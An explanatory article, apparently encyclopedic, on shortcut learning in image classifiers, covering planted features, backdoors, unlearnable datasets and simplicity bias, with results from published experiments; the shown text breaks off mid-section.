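# Shortcut learning with planted features: why an image classifier prefers an easy feature that does not generalise

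## What a planted shortcut is

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as frog, truck or ship. Most are neural networks, which compute the answer through long chains of simple arithmetic that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In shortcut learning, the network gets the right answers in training by relying on a feature other than the object in the picture, and it stops getting them right when that feature is missing. A planted shortcut is such a feature that a person added on purpose.

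Training starts from a collection of images, each labelled with its correct class. The untrained network has random weights, so its answers are no better than guesses. The training loss measures how bad they are. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. The network outputs a probability for every class, and the loss on one image is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. This is about 2.3 if the network spreads the probability evenly over ten classes, and 0.01 if it gives the correct class 99%. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes, for a small batch of images, which direction of change in every weight would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. Learning any regularity in the pixels that goes with the labels will lower the loss, even if that regularity isn't part of the object the label names.

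A large network can reach a low training loss by memorising its training images, so people hold some images back as a test set and count how many of those the network gets right. They usually split the collection at random, which makes the two sets statistically alike (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). The baseline is chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 10% with ten equally frequent classes.

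Experiments usually use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network small enough to train repeatedly. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured 94.69% test accuracy after training on ordinary data. When they added patterns too faint to notice to all the training images, kept every label correct and trained again, accuracy on the unmodified test images was 13.54%.

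### Three conditions

Suppose someone stamps a small square into the corner of every training image, red for frogs, blue for trucks and so on. The square is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training images, the trained network relies on it, and it does not predict the label in the images the classifier is meant for, which have no squares. The shape of the frog, which predicts the label in both sets of images, is a core feature.

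The data alone determine whether the square predicts the label in training and in use, but whether a network relies on the square also depends on the network. People often call something a "shortcut feature" on the basis of the data alone. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned the positions. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it is designed to run the same small filters over the whole image. The same correlation in the same data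 would therefore not have led to a shortcut in that network.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook, describes two ways to find out what a network relies on by changing the images. One can alter the object and see whether accuracy stays suspiciously high, or alter the suspect feature and see whether accuracy drops. The second test is more informative, because a drop also identifies what the network was using. It is easy to run with a planted shortcut, because whoever added the squares can leave them out.

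Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state much the same conditions in terms of probability, for programs that choose optimisation algorithms rather than image classifiers. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it adds nothing once the core part is known. They define shortcut learning as the predictor's reliance on the spurious part.

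The training condition can wrongly exclude planted features. If the animal's shape already determines the label completely, a planted square can't add any information about the label, so it fails the condition even if the network relies on it heavily. For planted shortcuts, it seems better to require only predictivity, meaning how well the feature alone determines the label in the training data.

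### Failure outside the training distribution

The best-known definition of a shortcut, from Geirhos and colleagues, sorts the rules a network might learn by which images they work on. Overfitting rules work only on the training images. Shortcuts also work on an i.i.d. test set but fail on images that differ systematically from the training images (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d.). The intended solution works on all three. In the star and moon pictures, at least three rules pass the i.i.d. test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People would expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended feature. Mucsányi and colleagues call a setting like this underspecified, meaning that several features would each give 100% training accuracy and the data do not settle which of them should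 count. It is therefore a little unfair to call the network's choice a mistake.

The CIFAR-10 test images are normally the easy, i.i.d. test. But Yu and colleagues point out in a footnote that planting patterns in the training images changes the training distribution, so clean test images are out-of-distribution for the trained network. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) likewise observe in *Unlearnable Examples* that noise present only in the training data breaks the i.i.d. assumption. So 13% on clean images is a different sort of failure from ordinary overfitting. If someone had held back a few thousand of the images with coloured squares and tested only on those, the network should have done very well, and they would have noticed nothing wrong.

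A newer attempt comes from Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, who object that the field still has no agreed formal definition. They find three readings in circulation: a shortcut is a feature that fails under distribution shift, or one whose link to the label is not causal, or one so brittle that small adversarial changes destroy it. (The coloured square fits the shift and causal readings. It sits badly with the brittle one, because a small change to the pixel values will not remove it.)

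Their own definition compares two features on pairs of images. For example, the images might be handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task might be to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Some pairs differ in colour but have both digits in the same group, while others share a colour but have digits in different groups. Each pair's score starts at 1 if the classifier gives both images the same answer and at 0 if not, and drops by 1 if their true labels agree.

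A classifier that uses only colour gives different answers to a red 3 and a green 2, whose labels agree, so that pair scores 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer to a red 3 and a red 8, whose labels differ, so that pair scores 1 − 0 = +1. Colour counts as a shortcut relative to the digit because the average score over pairs with different colours is lower than the average over pairs with different digit groups. The shortcut bias is half the gap between these averages, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, which is the maximum. A classifier that uses only the digit scores 0 on every pair, so its bias is 0.

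This definition is attractive because it applies to a particular trained network and gives a degree instead of a yes or no. But the formula doesn't account for the training set or for how easy a feature is to learn, although Li, Gai and Zhang name ease of learning as one of the two marks of a shortcut. They also prove that, if a core feature exists, any classifier whose accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut feature relative to that core feature. Under their definitions, the classifier's own output counts as a feature if it uses both labels, and an imperfect classifier's output is then a shortcut with the maximum bias. We can therefore conclude little from this theorem about whether any particular pattern in the data misled the network.

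Every printed digit has a colour that can conflict with its shape, but a clean photograph has no square. Applying the definition to planted patterns therefore requires squares on the test images too, including wrong ones, such as the blue truck square on a picture of a frog.

### A watermark that stays

In every example so far, the pattern has disappeared in use, but it could also persist. A photo agency might stamp its logo on every picture of a waterbird and on no picture of a landbird, and a network might learn to tell them apart by the logo. If the network only ever sorts that agency's pictures, has it taken a shortcut?

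By the three conditions it has not, because the logo still predicts the label in use. The textbook's definition of a spurious correlation gives the same result, since it requires a co-occurrence in development that is absent in deployment. In Li, Gai and Zhang's scheme, the logo even qualifies as a core feature if every image considered follows the agency's practice, because two images then match on the logo exactly when they match on the label. One of their theorems shows that a core feature can never be a shortcut.

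The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) leads to the opposite verdict. It defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a feature that is not relevant to the task as people intend it, and a logo is irrelevant to what makes a bird a waterbird, whether or not the logo persists. The definition of Geirhos and colleagues could support either verdict. They note that a network generalises when the features it selected are still present after the shift, as they are here, but removing the logos would create an out-of-distribution test that the network would fail.

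The three conditions suit someone who only wants the pictures sorted. But they also imply that the network acquires a shortcut on the day the agency drops its logo, even though none of its weights has changed. Including human intention in the definition avoids this, but then whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what somebody intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* itself acknowledges that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Both kinds of definition mostly agree on planted shortcuts, because the pattern is absent from the test images and nobody thinks it belongs to the task. This agreement is a good reason to study planted shortcuts.

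### Backdoors, wrong labels and other neighbours

A backdoor is the technique most similar to a planted shortcut. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to a few training images and commonly relabels those images as a target class. The trained network behaves normally until it receives an image with the patch, which it assigns to the target class. The mechanism is arguably the same as in a planted shortcut, since the network has tied a spurious feature to a label, but the use is different. A backdoor is useful only if the network stays accurate on clean images, and the attacker must add the trigger again at test time to control the output. A planted shortcut ruins accuracy on clean images because the network relies on a feature that is absent at test time. Huang and colleagues dismiss backdoors as a means of protecting data because they leave that accuracy intact.

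Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, but also claim that training on such data degrades performance on all inputs, perturbed or clean. This is hard to accept for images that carry the same pattern as the training images, since the effect depends on the network having learned to associate the pattern with the label.

A planted shortcut can spoil a training set while leaving every label correct. Every frog is still labelled "frog", so checking the labels does not reveal the problem. Wrong labels can also spoil a training set. Networks can memorise even random labels, a 2017 result that Li, Gai and Zhang recall, but random labels give the network nothing in the pixels that it can use on more than one image. A planted pattern gives it a second, very regular cue to the correct label.

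An adversarial example involves a similar faint change, but to a test image after training, when the network's weights are fixed. Someone alters the image so slightly that no person would notice, yet the network's answer flips. The same kind of noise can also be added to training images, which Yu and colleagues count among the known ways of planting a shortcut, so adversarial examples and planted shortcuts differ in when and why the images are changed.

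Some features correlate with the label without anyone having planted them, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. Correlation alone does not make a feature a shortcut, as the stars and moons example showed. Geirhos and colleagues call a feature that merely correlates with the label a "shortcut opportunity", which a given network may or may not use.

### Who plants them, and why

A planted shortcut is an artificial correlation, such as class-predictive pixels, that researchers add to training images as a controlled experiment. They then record how far accuracy drops on clean images. Geirhos and colleagues list several toy datasets of this type, including Shift-MNIST. The experimenter knows where the planted feature is and how well it predicts the label, and can remove it, none of which is true of a natural shortcut such as the grass in photos of cows.

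Data owners plant shortcuts to make their pictures useless to anyone who scrapes the web for training material, and the result is called an unlearnable dataset. Huang and colleagues had this purpose in mind, and give the example of a selfie that should still look fine as a profile picture. A stamped square would spoil the picture, so the owner instead adds a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixel values. The perturbation budget limits the size of these changes. It is commonly 8/255, which lets each value move at most 8 steps up or down on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation can be the same for all images of a class (class-wise) or differ from image to image (sample-wise).

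Huang and colleagues assume that the owner can alter only their own images, cannot change them again after release and cannot influence the training. In one of the more realistic trials, Yu and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The trained network recognised those 50 in only 13.6% of test images, compared with more than 80% for everyone else. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey five families of protective methods, including this one. They find that researchers have mostly tested the methods against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

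The third motive is sabotage. Someone who wants a competitor's model to fail can slip perturbed images into its training data. The technique is then called an availability attack, because it makes the data unavailable for learning. Li, Chen and colleagues distinguish unlearnable data from this sort of poisoning by whether the intent is protective or malicious, and they warn that the same methods could be used for anti-competitive purposes. Nobody can tell which intent was behind a dataset from the images alone.

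Papers use different names for the same roles, which can badly mislead a newcomer. Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender". *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) calls the same person, doing the same thing for the same reason, the "attacker", and calls whoever trains on the images the "victim". Zhang and colleagues call the owner the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary", and remark that they are "inverting the classical usage". "Data owner" and "model trainer" are safer terms because they describe what each party does without implying who is in the wrong.

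## When the planted feature and the object predict the label equally well

A network can be expected to use a planted feature that predicts the label better than the object does. Underspecified training sets, in which both features fit the labels perfectly or nearly so, are more revealing because accuracy does not favour either feature.

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) made every dog picture in a set of photographs brighter and every cat picture darker, then trained a standard deep network to tell the animals apart. The network classified 100% of the altered pictures correctly in both the training and test sets. On unaltered test pictures it scored 43.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The altered pictures still showed the whole animal, but the network had evidently learned to sort them by brightness and ignore body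 shape, whiskers and the animals' other features.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues explain this by frequency. The brightness cue is in every training picture, while whiskers or a particular outline appear in only some of them. The frequent feature gets more updates and reduces the loss early, which leaves little gradient for the other features. They named this effect gradient starvation. The explanation is plausible, but it means the comparison was not quite equal, because no single part of the dog identifies the class in every picture, even if the whole dog may. A fairer comparison needs an object that is as constant as the planted cue.

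### Why the loss does not penalise ignoring the digit

Handwritten digits come closer to this. MNIST is a standard set of small greyscale pictures, each showing a single digit and nothing else. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made two altered versions, called shiftMNIST. In the pixel version, they lit one pixel on the left edge of each training picture, in a position that identified the digit. In the texture version, they put a patch of texture behind the digit, using a different type of texture for each of the ten digits. In the test pictures, they left out the pixel or paired textures and digits at random.

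An ordinary ResNet made no errors on either training set. It misclassified 73.80% of test digits without the pixel and 87.83% of test digits with random textures, where guessing gives 90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because removing the pixel only takes away the cue, while a random texture belongs to the wrong digit nine times out of ten. A network that used only texture would therefore have an error of about 90%. The ResNet's error was close to that, so it made almost no use of the digit's shape. In the pixel version it still classified 26% of digits correctly, so it may have learned a little about shape.

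Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a training picture shows a 3 and has a lit pixel in the position that marks a 3. A network that uses only the pixel has the same loss on this picture as one that uses both the pixel and the shape, if both give the correct class a probability of 99%.

They make the argument precise with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. They split what the network computes into the part that determines its answer, z_s, and the remainder, z_n. They also use an invertible network, meaning that one can reconstruct the picture exactly from z_s and z_n together, so no information about it gets lost along the way. The information that a picture x carries about its label y is then

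I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s),

where the last term is what z_n would add for someone who already knew z_s. Training with cross-entropy raises I(y; z_s). Identifying one of ten equally frequent digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the pixel alone supplies all of them. I(y; z_s) can therefore reach its maximum without any contribution from the digit's shape. The last term is then zero, and the information about shape can sit in z_n at no cost to the loss.

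The argument is right, but it applies equally to both features, because cross-entropy doesn't penalise a network for ignoring the pixel either. It explains how a network can use only one feature without penalty, but not why the network uses the pixel rather than the object.

To fix this, they train a second network to read the label from z_n while training the main network to prevent it, which should force the information about shape into z_s. With the same invertible architecture, this change to the loss reduced the error from 57.09% to 34.73% in the pixel version and from 73.71% to 59.99% in the texture version. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how the test pictures differ, z_s keeps all the information about the label if none is left in z_n. Since even the lower error is about 35%, the training presumably left some of that information in z_n.

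### Shuffling one feature at a time

Removing a planted feature shows that the network needed it. It is weaker evidence about whether the network also used the object, because every training picture had the feature, and the network could fail just because a picture without it is unfamiliar. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use a test that leaves every feature in place and breaks only the tested feature's link to the label.

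Their image data have two classes. Each image in one class is an MNIST zero stacked on top of a CIFAR-10 automobile, and each image in the other is an MNIST one on top of a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class. The test on a trained network goes as follows:

1. Measure the network's performance on ordinary test images.
2. Cut the digits off, shuffle them across the images and stick them back on. Every image keeps its vehicle and its label. Each digit is still a normal zero or one, but it no longer predicts the label.
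3. Measure again. If performance drops to chance, the network relied on the digit.
4. Go back to the original images and shuffle the vehicles instead, so that every image keeps its digit and its label. If performance stays the same, the network made no use of the vehicle.

Accuracy can miss a small effect of the vehicle on the network's output. If the digit always determined the predicted class and the vehicle only shifted the score slightly towards the correct one, accuracy with shuffled digits would be 50%, the same as if the network ignored vehicles. Shah and colleagues therefore also report the AUC (here the area under the precision-recall curve), which depends on how well the network's scores rank images of one class above those of the other. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one when the classes are equally large. The network in this example would still rank trucks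 above automobiles among images with the same digit, which would give an AUC of about 0.8.

Four well-known convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) were tested on three datasets with different pairs of digits and objects. The average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.54 with shuffled digits, and 1.00 in every case with shuffled vehicles. The spread of output scores hardly changed when a truck replaced an automobile, so the networks were about as confident when the two halves of an image belonged to different classes as when they matched.

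The vehicles were learnable. GoogLeNet told automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the images had no digits. Digits allow 100%, so they were slightly more predictive on new images, but a gap of about five percentage points seems too small to explain why the networks made essentially no use of the vehicles.

### One pixel per image

The digit fills half of each stacked image. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced the planted feature to a single pixel in ordinary colour photographs. They chose one position and one colour for each class, and set the pixel at that position to that colour in every training image of the class. For example, all frogs might get a pure white pixel at one spot, and all ships a pure red one at another.

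The search for the pixel covers all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and eight extreme colours (red, green and blue each either off or at full strength), which makes 8,192 candidates per class. Each candidate's score is the average size of the change it would cause across the images of the class, divided by the variance of that change. The best candidate therefore differs from the original pixel strongly and by a similar amount in nearly every image. The search takes about 30 seconds for the dataset and uses no neural network.

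A ResNet-18 trained on the modified images had 15.56% clean test accuracy, compared with 94.01% after training on the original images. DenseNet-121 fell from 94.10% to 11.45%. Two small vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and depend much less on convolution, fell from 87.46% and 88.98% to about 18%. Wu and colleagues also trained one architecture in six sizes, from 0.37 million to 146 million weights, and clean test accuracy stayed between 15% and 22%, with no trend as size increased. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, ResNet-18 fell from 76.18% to 9.68%. This is still well above the chance level of 1%, so the network had not ignored the objects entirely.

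The pixel-trained ResNet-18 also classified only 15.48% of its own training images correctly once the pixel was removed. It had seen these images many times, identical except for that pixel, but had not even memorised them in a usable way.

Wu and colleagues also ran a shuffling test, in which they moved each pixel change, together with its label, to a different image. The network gave the label that came with the pixel change in 72.43% of cases, compared with 9.82% for a network trained on clean images. The 72% probably understates the reliance on the pixel. The test, as they define it, adds the difference between the planted colour and the old image's colour to the new image, which does not generally reproduce the planted colour. For example, if a frog picture has a brightness of 0.3 at the chosen spot and the target is 1, the difference is 0.7. Adding 0.7 to a picture with a brightness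 of 0.1 there gives 0.8 instead of 1.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with worst-case small changes, did not weaken this shortcut, because the change to the one pixel is much larger than those changes.

### Features of graded complexity

In all these experiments, the classifier relied on the feature that seemed easier, but so far that is only an impression. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which the difficulty of each feature is known exactly. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to determine which of two classes the example belongs to. They also rotated the data at random so that the features would not line up with the network's inputs.

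One of the 50 numbers is a linear feature. It lies between 0.1 and 1 for the positive class and between −1 and −0.1 for the negative class, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features. In a 5-slab, the number's range splits into five intervals that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four thresholds to separate them. A 7-slab has seven intervals and needs six thresholds.

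Small fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear feature alone. When Shah and colleagues shuffled it, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.51. When they shuffled all 49 of the 5-slabs at once, the AUC stayed at 1.00. The result was the same for a wide fully connected network with one linear feature and 249 slabs. Every feature is present in every example, so frequency can't explain the preference. A lack of capacity or data can't explain it either, because the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100% once the linear feature was gone.

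In another dataset, Shah and colleagues combined one 5-slab with 49 7-slabs. The networks relied entirely on the 5-slab, although they had not used 5-slabs when a linear feature was available. Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on how complex it is compared with the other features. If all 50 features are 5-slabs, networks with different random starting weights rely on different ones. Shah and colleagues call the general tendency to rely on the simplest features simplicity bias, and describe it as extreme because the networks made no measurable use of the more complex features.

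The result is surprising because earlier theory about linear networks gave reason to expect that deeper networks would also combine all the evidence. It had shown that linear networks trained by gradient descent on data that a linear rule can separate end up with the largest margin available. The margin is the distance from an example to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, and a classifier that averages over all the features has a much larger margin than one that uses a single feature.

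Shah and colleagues prove that this hope fails for a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. The label y is +1 or −1, and the linear feature equals y. The slab feature is 0 when y is −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when y is +1. The remaining coordinates are noise. At the start of training, the update to the weight connecting a feature to a hidden unit is proportional to the average of y times the feature over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear feature, this product is y × y = 1 on every example, so the contributions add up. For the slab feature, it is 0 for the negative class and +1 or −1 equally often for the positive class, so the contributions nearly cancel. After a number of steps that does not grow with the number of coordinates d, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab by a factor of roughly √d, and the slab weights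 have hardly moved.

The preference also holds when the easy feature is slightly less predictive. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and paired it with 7-slab features that predict all of them. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network. The best networks still had a test accuracy of about 95%, and shuffling the noisy linear feature reduced this to 50%.

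Starting weights make some difference. When Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified by 7-slabs and trained it on data with a linear feature, it kept part of its reliance on the slabs but came to use the linear feature as well. Starting weights seem to matter less with the one-pixel shortcut. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 and continued training it on the images with planted pixels, and it still ended up doing badly on clean images. A clean-trained ResNet-18 already classifies 99.52% of the pixel images correctly, so there was very little to gain by learning the pixel.

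### Colour before orientation

Experiments with more than two natural-looking features can rank them by which the network prefers. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used pictures of simple figures on a black background that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three values of each. In the training set, each value of one feature always appeared with the same values of the other three. Class 1 might contain only small red squares at one angle, and class 2 only medium green ellipses at another. A network could therefore classify the training images perfectly using any one of the four features.

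Four cues with three values each allow 81 combinations, of which the training set contains three. The test set contains all 81, and the network gets four scores, one with each cue as the correct answer. A network that classifies by colour alone scores 100% when colour is the correct answer and 33.3% when any other cue is. As in the shuffling test, crossing the cues breaks the links between them.

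Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, with ten random starts each. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other cues, so they did not use scale, shape or orientation. The ResNet made some use of the other cues, relying on scale most, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a valid cue, scale took its place.

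Scimeca and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues and two values of each. The networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated. A network trained on data in which age and ethnicity coincide may well sort people by ethnicity. None of the three cues on its own accounted for the networks' perfect score on faces with matching cues, which Scimeca and colleagues take as a sign of a further, unlabelled cue. That is one possible explanation, but a network that took a majority vote of the three cues would also be perfect when they match, and would agree with each single cue only 75% of the time overall.

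### What "simple" means

The claim that networks use the simplest feature is circular unless we can tell which feature is simplest without looking at which one the network used.

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. The number is one for the linear feature, four for a 5-slab and six for a 7-slab. This definition passes the test on artificial data, because anyone can count the pieces before training, and the count correctly predicted that the classifier would rely on the linear feature over the 5-slab and on the 5-slab over the 7-slabs.

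Counting pieces is much less helpful with photographs. Shah and colleagues call the digits simple and the vehicles complex by analogy with the linear feature and the slabs, without counting pieces for either. Ranking a zero as simpler than a truck rests on intuition, though probably nobody would dispute it. A rough count is sometimes possible for the planted cues in the other experiments. A single threshold on average brightness probably separates most of the brightened dogs from the darkened cats. The lit pixel in shiftMNIST needs only one weight for each of the ten positions.

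Scimeca and colleagues start from the Kolmogorov complexity of a cue, which is the length of the shortest program that assigns the right labels by that cue. No algorithm can compute this in general, so they approximate it by training 20-layer ResNets of various widths on one cue at a time. For each cue, they record the parameter count of the smallest network that gets its training error below 1%. None of the networks they tried, even the largest, reached this threshold for orientation.

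| Cue | Parameters needed for this cue alone | Rank in the ResNet's preference | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The parameter count ranks the cues in the same order as the preference does. Measuring it requires training on each cue separately, so one could predict the preference before training on the cues together, rather than relabel it afterwards. The evidence is thin, however. A random ordering of four cues would be right once in 24 tries, and only the ResNet gave a full ranking to compare with, since the other two networks used almost nothing but colour.

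Scimeca and colleagues also use description length to explain the preference. In the earlier theory they rely on, a network with randomly chosen weights computes a particular function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the complexity of f and a and b are constants. Simple functions thus take up an exponentially larger share of the space of possible weights, and training is more likely to end in one of them. However, the theory is about random weights, and gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random.

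Scimeca and colleagues could not measure the shares directly, so they looked at basins of attraction, the regions of starting weights from which training leads to a given cue. They took a network that already used one cue, such as orientation, randomly disturbed its weights, retrained it on the data with matching cues, and recorded how large the disturbance had to be before the network switched cue. Networks that used colour returned to colour even after large disturbances, while the others gradually switched to colour. They describe the observed preference as largely following the same order as the basins, but shape ranked above scale in the basin results and below it in the observed preference.

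A bigger difficulty with the basins is that a large basin for colour is nearly the same fact as a strong preference for colour, because a basin is defined as the set of starting points from which training ends with that cue. Either can be found only by training the networks. An observation by Wu and colleagues has the same problem. They found that when training accuracy first reached 90%, the weights had moved much less from their starting values on the pixel images than on clean ones. They conclude that gradient descent finds a nearby solution, but nobody knows which solution is nearby until training has found it.

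The number of linear pieces depends only on the data, but the parameter count also depends on the family of networks, and another family could rank cues by simplicity in a different order. As the star and moon pictures showed, a convolutional network may be unable to use a cue that a fully connected network can use, so a measure of simplicity for images has to take the architecture into account.

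## Shortcuts too faint to see, and what makes them easy to learn

The perturbations in an unlearnable dataset are hard to notice, unlike a lit pixel or a pasted digit. Several methods based on very different ideas produce them, and researchers have tried to find the property that makes them all work.

### The two-level objective

Each training image x_i, with label y_i, gets a small perturbation δ_i. The data owner wants to

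choose the δ_i to maximise the average of ℓ(f*(x), y) over clean test images,

where f* is the network that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x_i + δ_i), y_i) over the training images.

Here ℓ is the loss on one image, and every δ_i must stay within the perturbation budget. The problem has two levels because the owner chooses the perturbations, the model trainer then fits a network to the perturbed images, and the owner's objective depends only on that network's errors. To measure the exact effect of changing the perturbations, the owner would have to train a new network from scratch. For CIFAR-10, the owner also has to choose about 154 million numbers, one for each of the 3,072 pixel values in every training image. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, and the methods differ in what they solve instead.

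Some methods approximate both levels. One, as Yu and colleagues describe, repeatedly trains a stand-in network for a few steps on the current perturbed images and then adjusts the perturbations to raise that network's loss on clean images. Another, NTGA, avoids this alternation by using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train.

Huang and colleagues introduced error-minimising noise, whose optimisation problem does not include the clean test images. The method alternates between training a stand-in network on the perturbed images and changing the perturbations to reduce that network's training loss further. The idea is that a loss close to zero leaves almost no gradient, so a network learns little else from the picture.

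To make adversarial perturbations, the owner uses a network already trained on clean images and changes each picture to make this network less confident in the correct class or more confident in a wrong one. For example, the owner might add faint traces that the trained network associates with trucks to every frog picture, while keeping the label "frog". A new network trained on these pictures can then learn to associate those traces with frogs.

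The last family needs no network. The owner generates random patterns with a different fixed recipe for each class and adds them to the pictures.

Training on images with either error-minimising or adversarial noise can leave a network with low accuracy on clean images, even though the first makes the training images easier for the network and the second makes them harder. When Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on each, clean test accuracy was 19.93% with error-minimising noise and 6.25% with adversarial noise.

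### Why a faint pattern can be a strong signal

A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, but it can affect all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture (red, green and blue at each of 1,024 positions). The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If every value moves by the full 8/255, the length is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

The content of the picture is much larger by this measure. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a typical picture is about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, away from the average picture. However, the content varies from one frog picture to the next, while the class-wise perturbation is the same in all of them.

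Suppose every frog picture has the same random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 added to its pixel values, which is too faint for anyone to see. A detector can add the pixel values where the pattern is positive, subtract them where it is negative, and divide the total by √3,072. The pattern raises this score by 1.74 in every frog picture. The content of the pictures contributes positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel, and what remains varies between pictures with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The pattern's contribution is therefore about seven times the typical variation from the content.

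This works less well for some patterns of the same length. Brightening every frog image by 8/255, or about 3%, also gives a length of 1.74, but photographs differ in overall brightness by far more than that, so the natural variation would hide the signal.

The calculation also depends on the pattern pointing the same way in all the frog pictures. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments that show this. When every image gets its own random noise, ResNet-18 still reaches about 90% accuracy on clean test images, but when all images of a class share the same noise, accuracy drops to around 10%.

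### The argument from linear separability

Yu and colleagues offer the best-known account of what the methods have in common. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The perturbations that existing methods produce are linearly separable, or very nearly so.
2. Linearly separable patterns that someone makes without any network do about as much damage.
3. Linear separability is therefore what makes unlearnable data work.

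To test the first premise, they took the perturbations without the pictures, scaled each to length 1 and gave it the label of the image it came from. They then fitted a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. It correctly classified 100% of the perturbations for four of the five kinds they tried, and 91.5% for the fifth, adversarial perturbations that only push away from the correct class. The same kind of model fitted 49.9% of the clean images.

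These accuracies were measured on the data used for fitting, so they could reflect memorisation. But the model has only 30,720 weights for 50,000 perturbations, and it could hardly have reached 100% unless the perturbations of each class had something in common. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the separability came from ReLU, the piecewise linear function used in most image networks. They replaced it with a smooth function in the networks that generate the perturbations, and a linear model fitted to the resulting perturbations still classified 92.7% to 100% of them correctly.

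For the second premise, they made patterns as follows:

1. Assign each class its own corner of a high-dimensional cube.
2. For each image, draw a random point near the corner of its class. Every image gets a different pattern, but a flat boundary can separate the classes.
3. Arrange the coordinates of the point in a grid and enlarge each one into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. Crop the result to the size of the picture, scale it to a length of about 1.30 and add it to the picture.

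This takes less than three seconds for CIFAR-10 on one processor core, compared with about an hour on a graphics processor for error-minimising or adversarial noise. These are the faint patterns from the opening example, which cut ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 13.54%. Accuracy for other networks ranged from 10.6% (DenseNet-121) to 28.3% (VGG-11). On 100 classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%.

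The experiments are convincing, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Several successful methods share a property, but this doesn't show that a method needs it. The synthetic patterns are both separable and blocky, so the second premise doesn't establish which property made them effective.

### A pattern that a linear model cannot read

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed patterns around the way a convolutional network processes pictures. They generated the patterns with an autoregressive process, in which each new value is a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones. Suppose the rule for one class is that each number is the average of the two before it. Starting from 4 and 0, the sequence continues 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25. Starting from 1 and 3, it continues 2, 2.5, 2.25. The sequences look different, but a filter that averages two consecutive numbers and subtracts the next one gives zero everywhere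 in both. On 1, 2, 3, 4, which follows another rule, the filter gives −1.5 each time.

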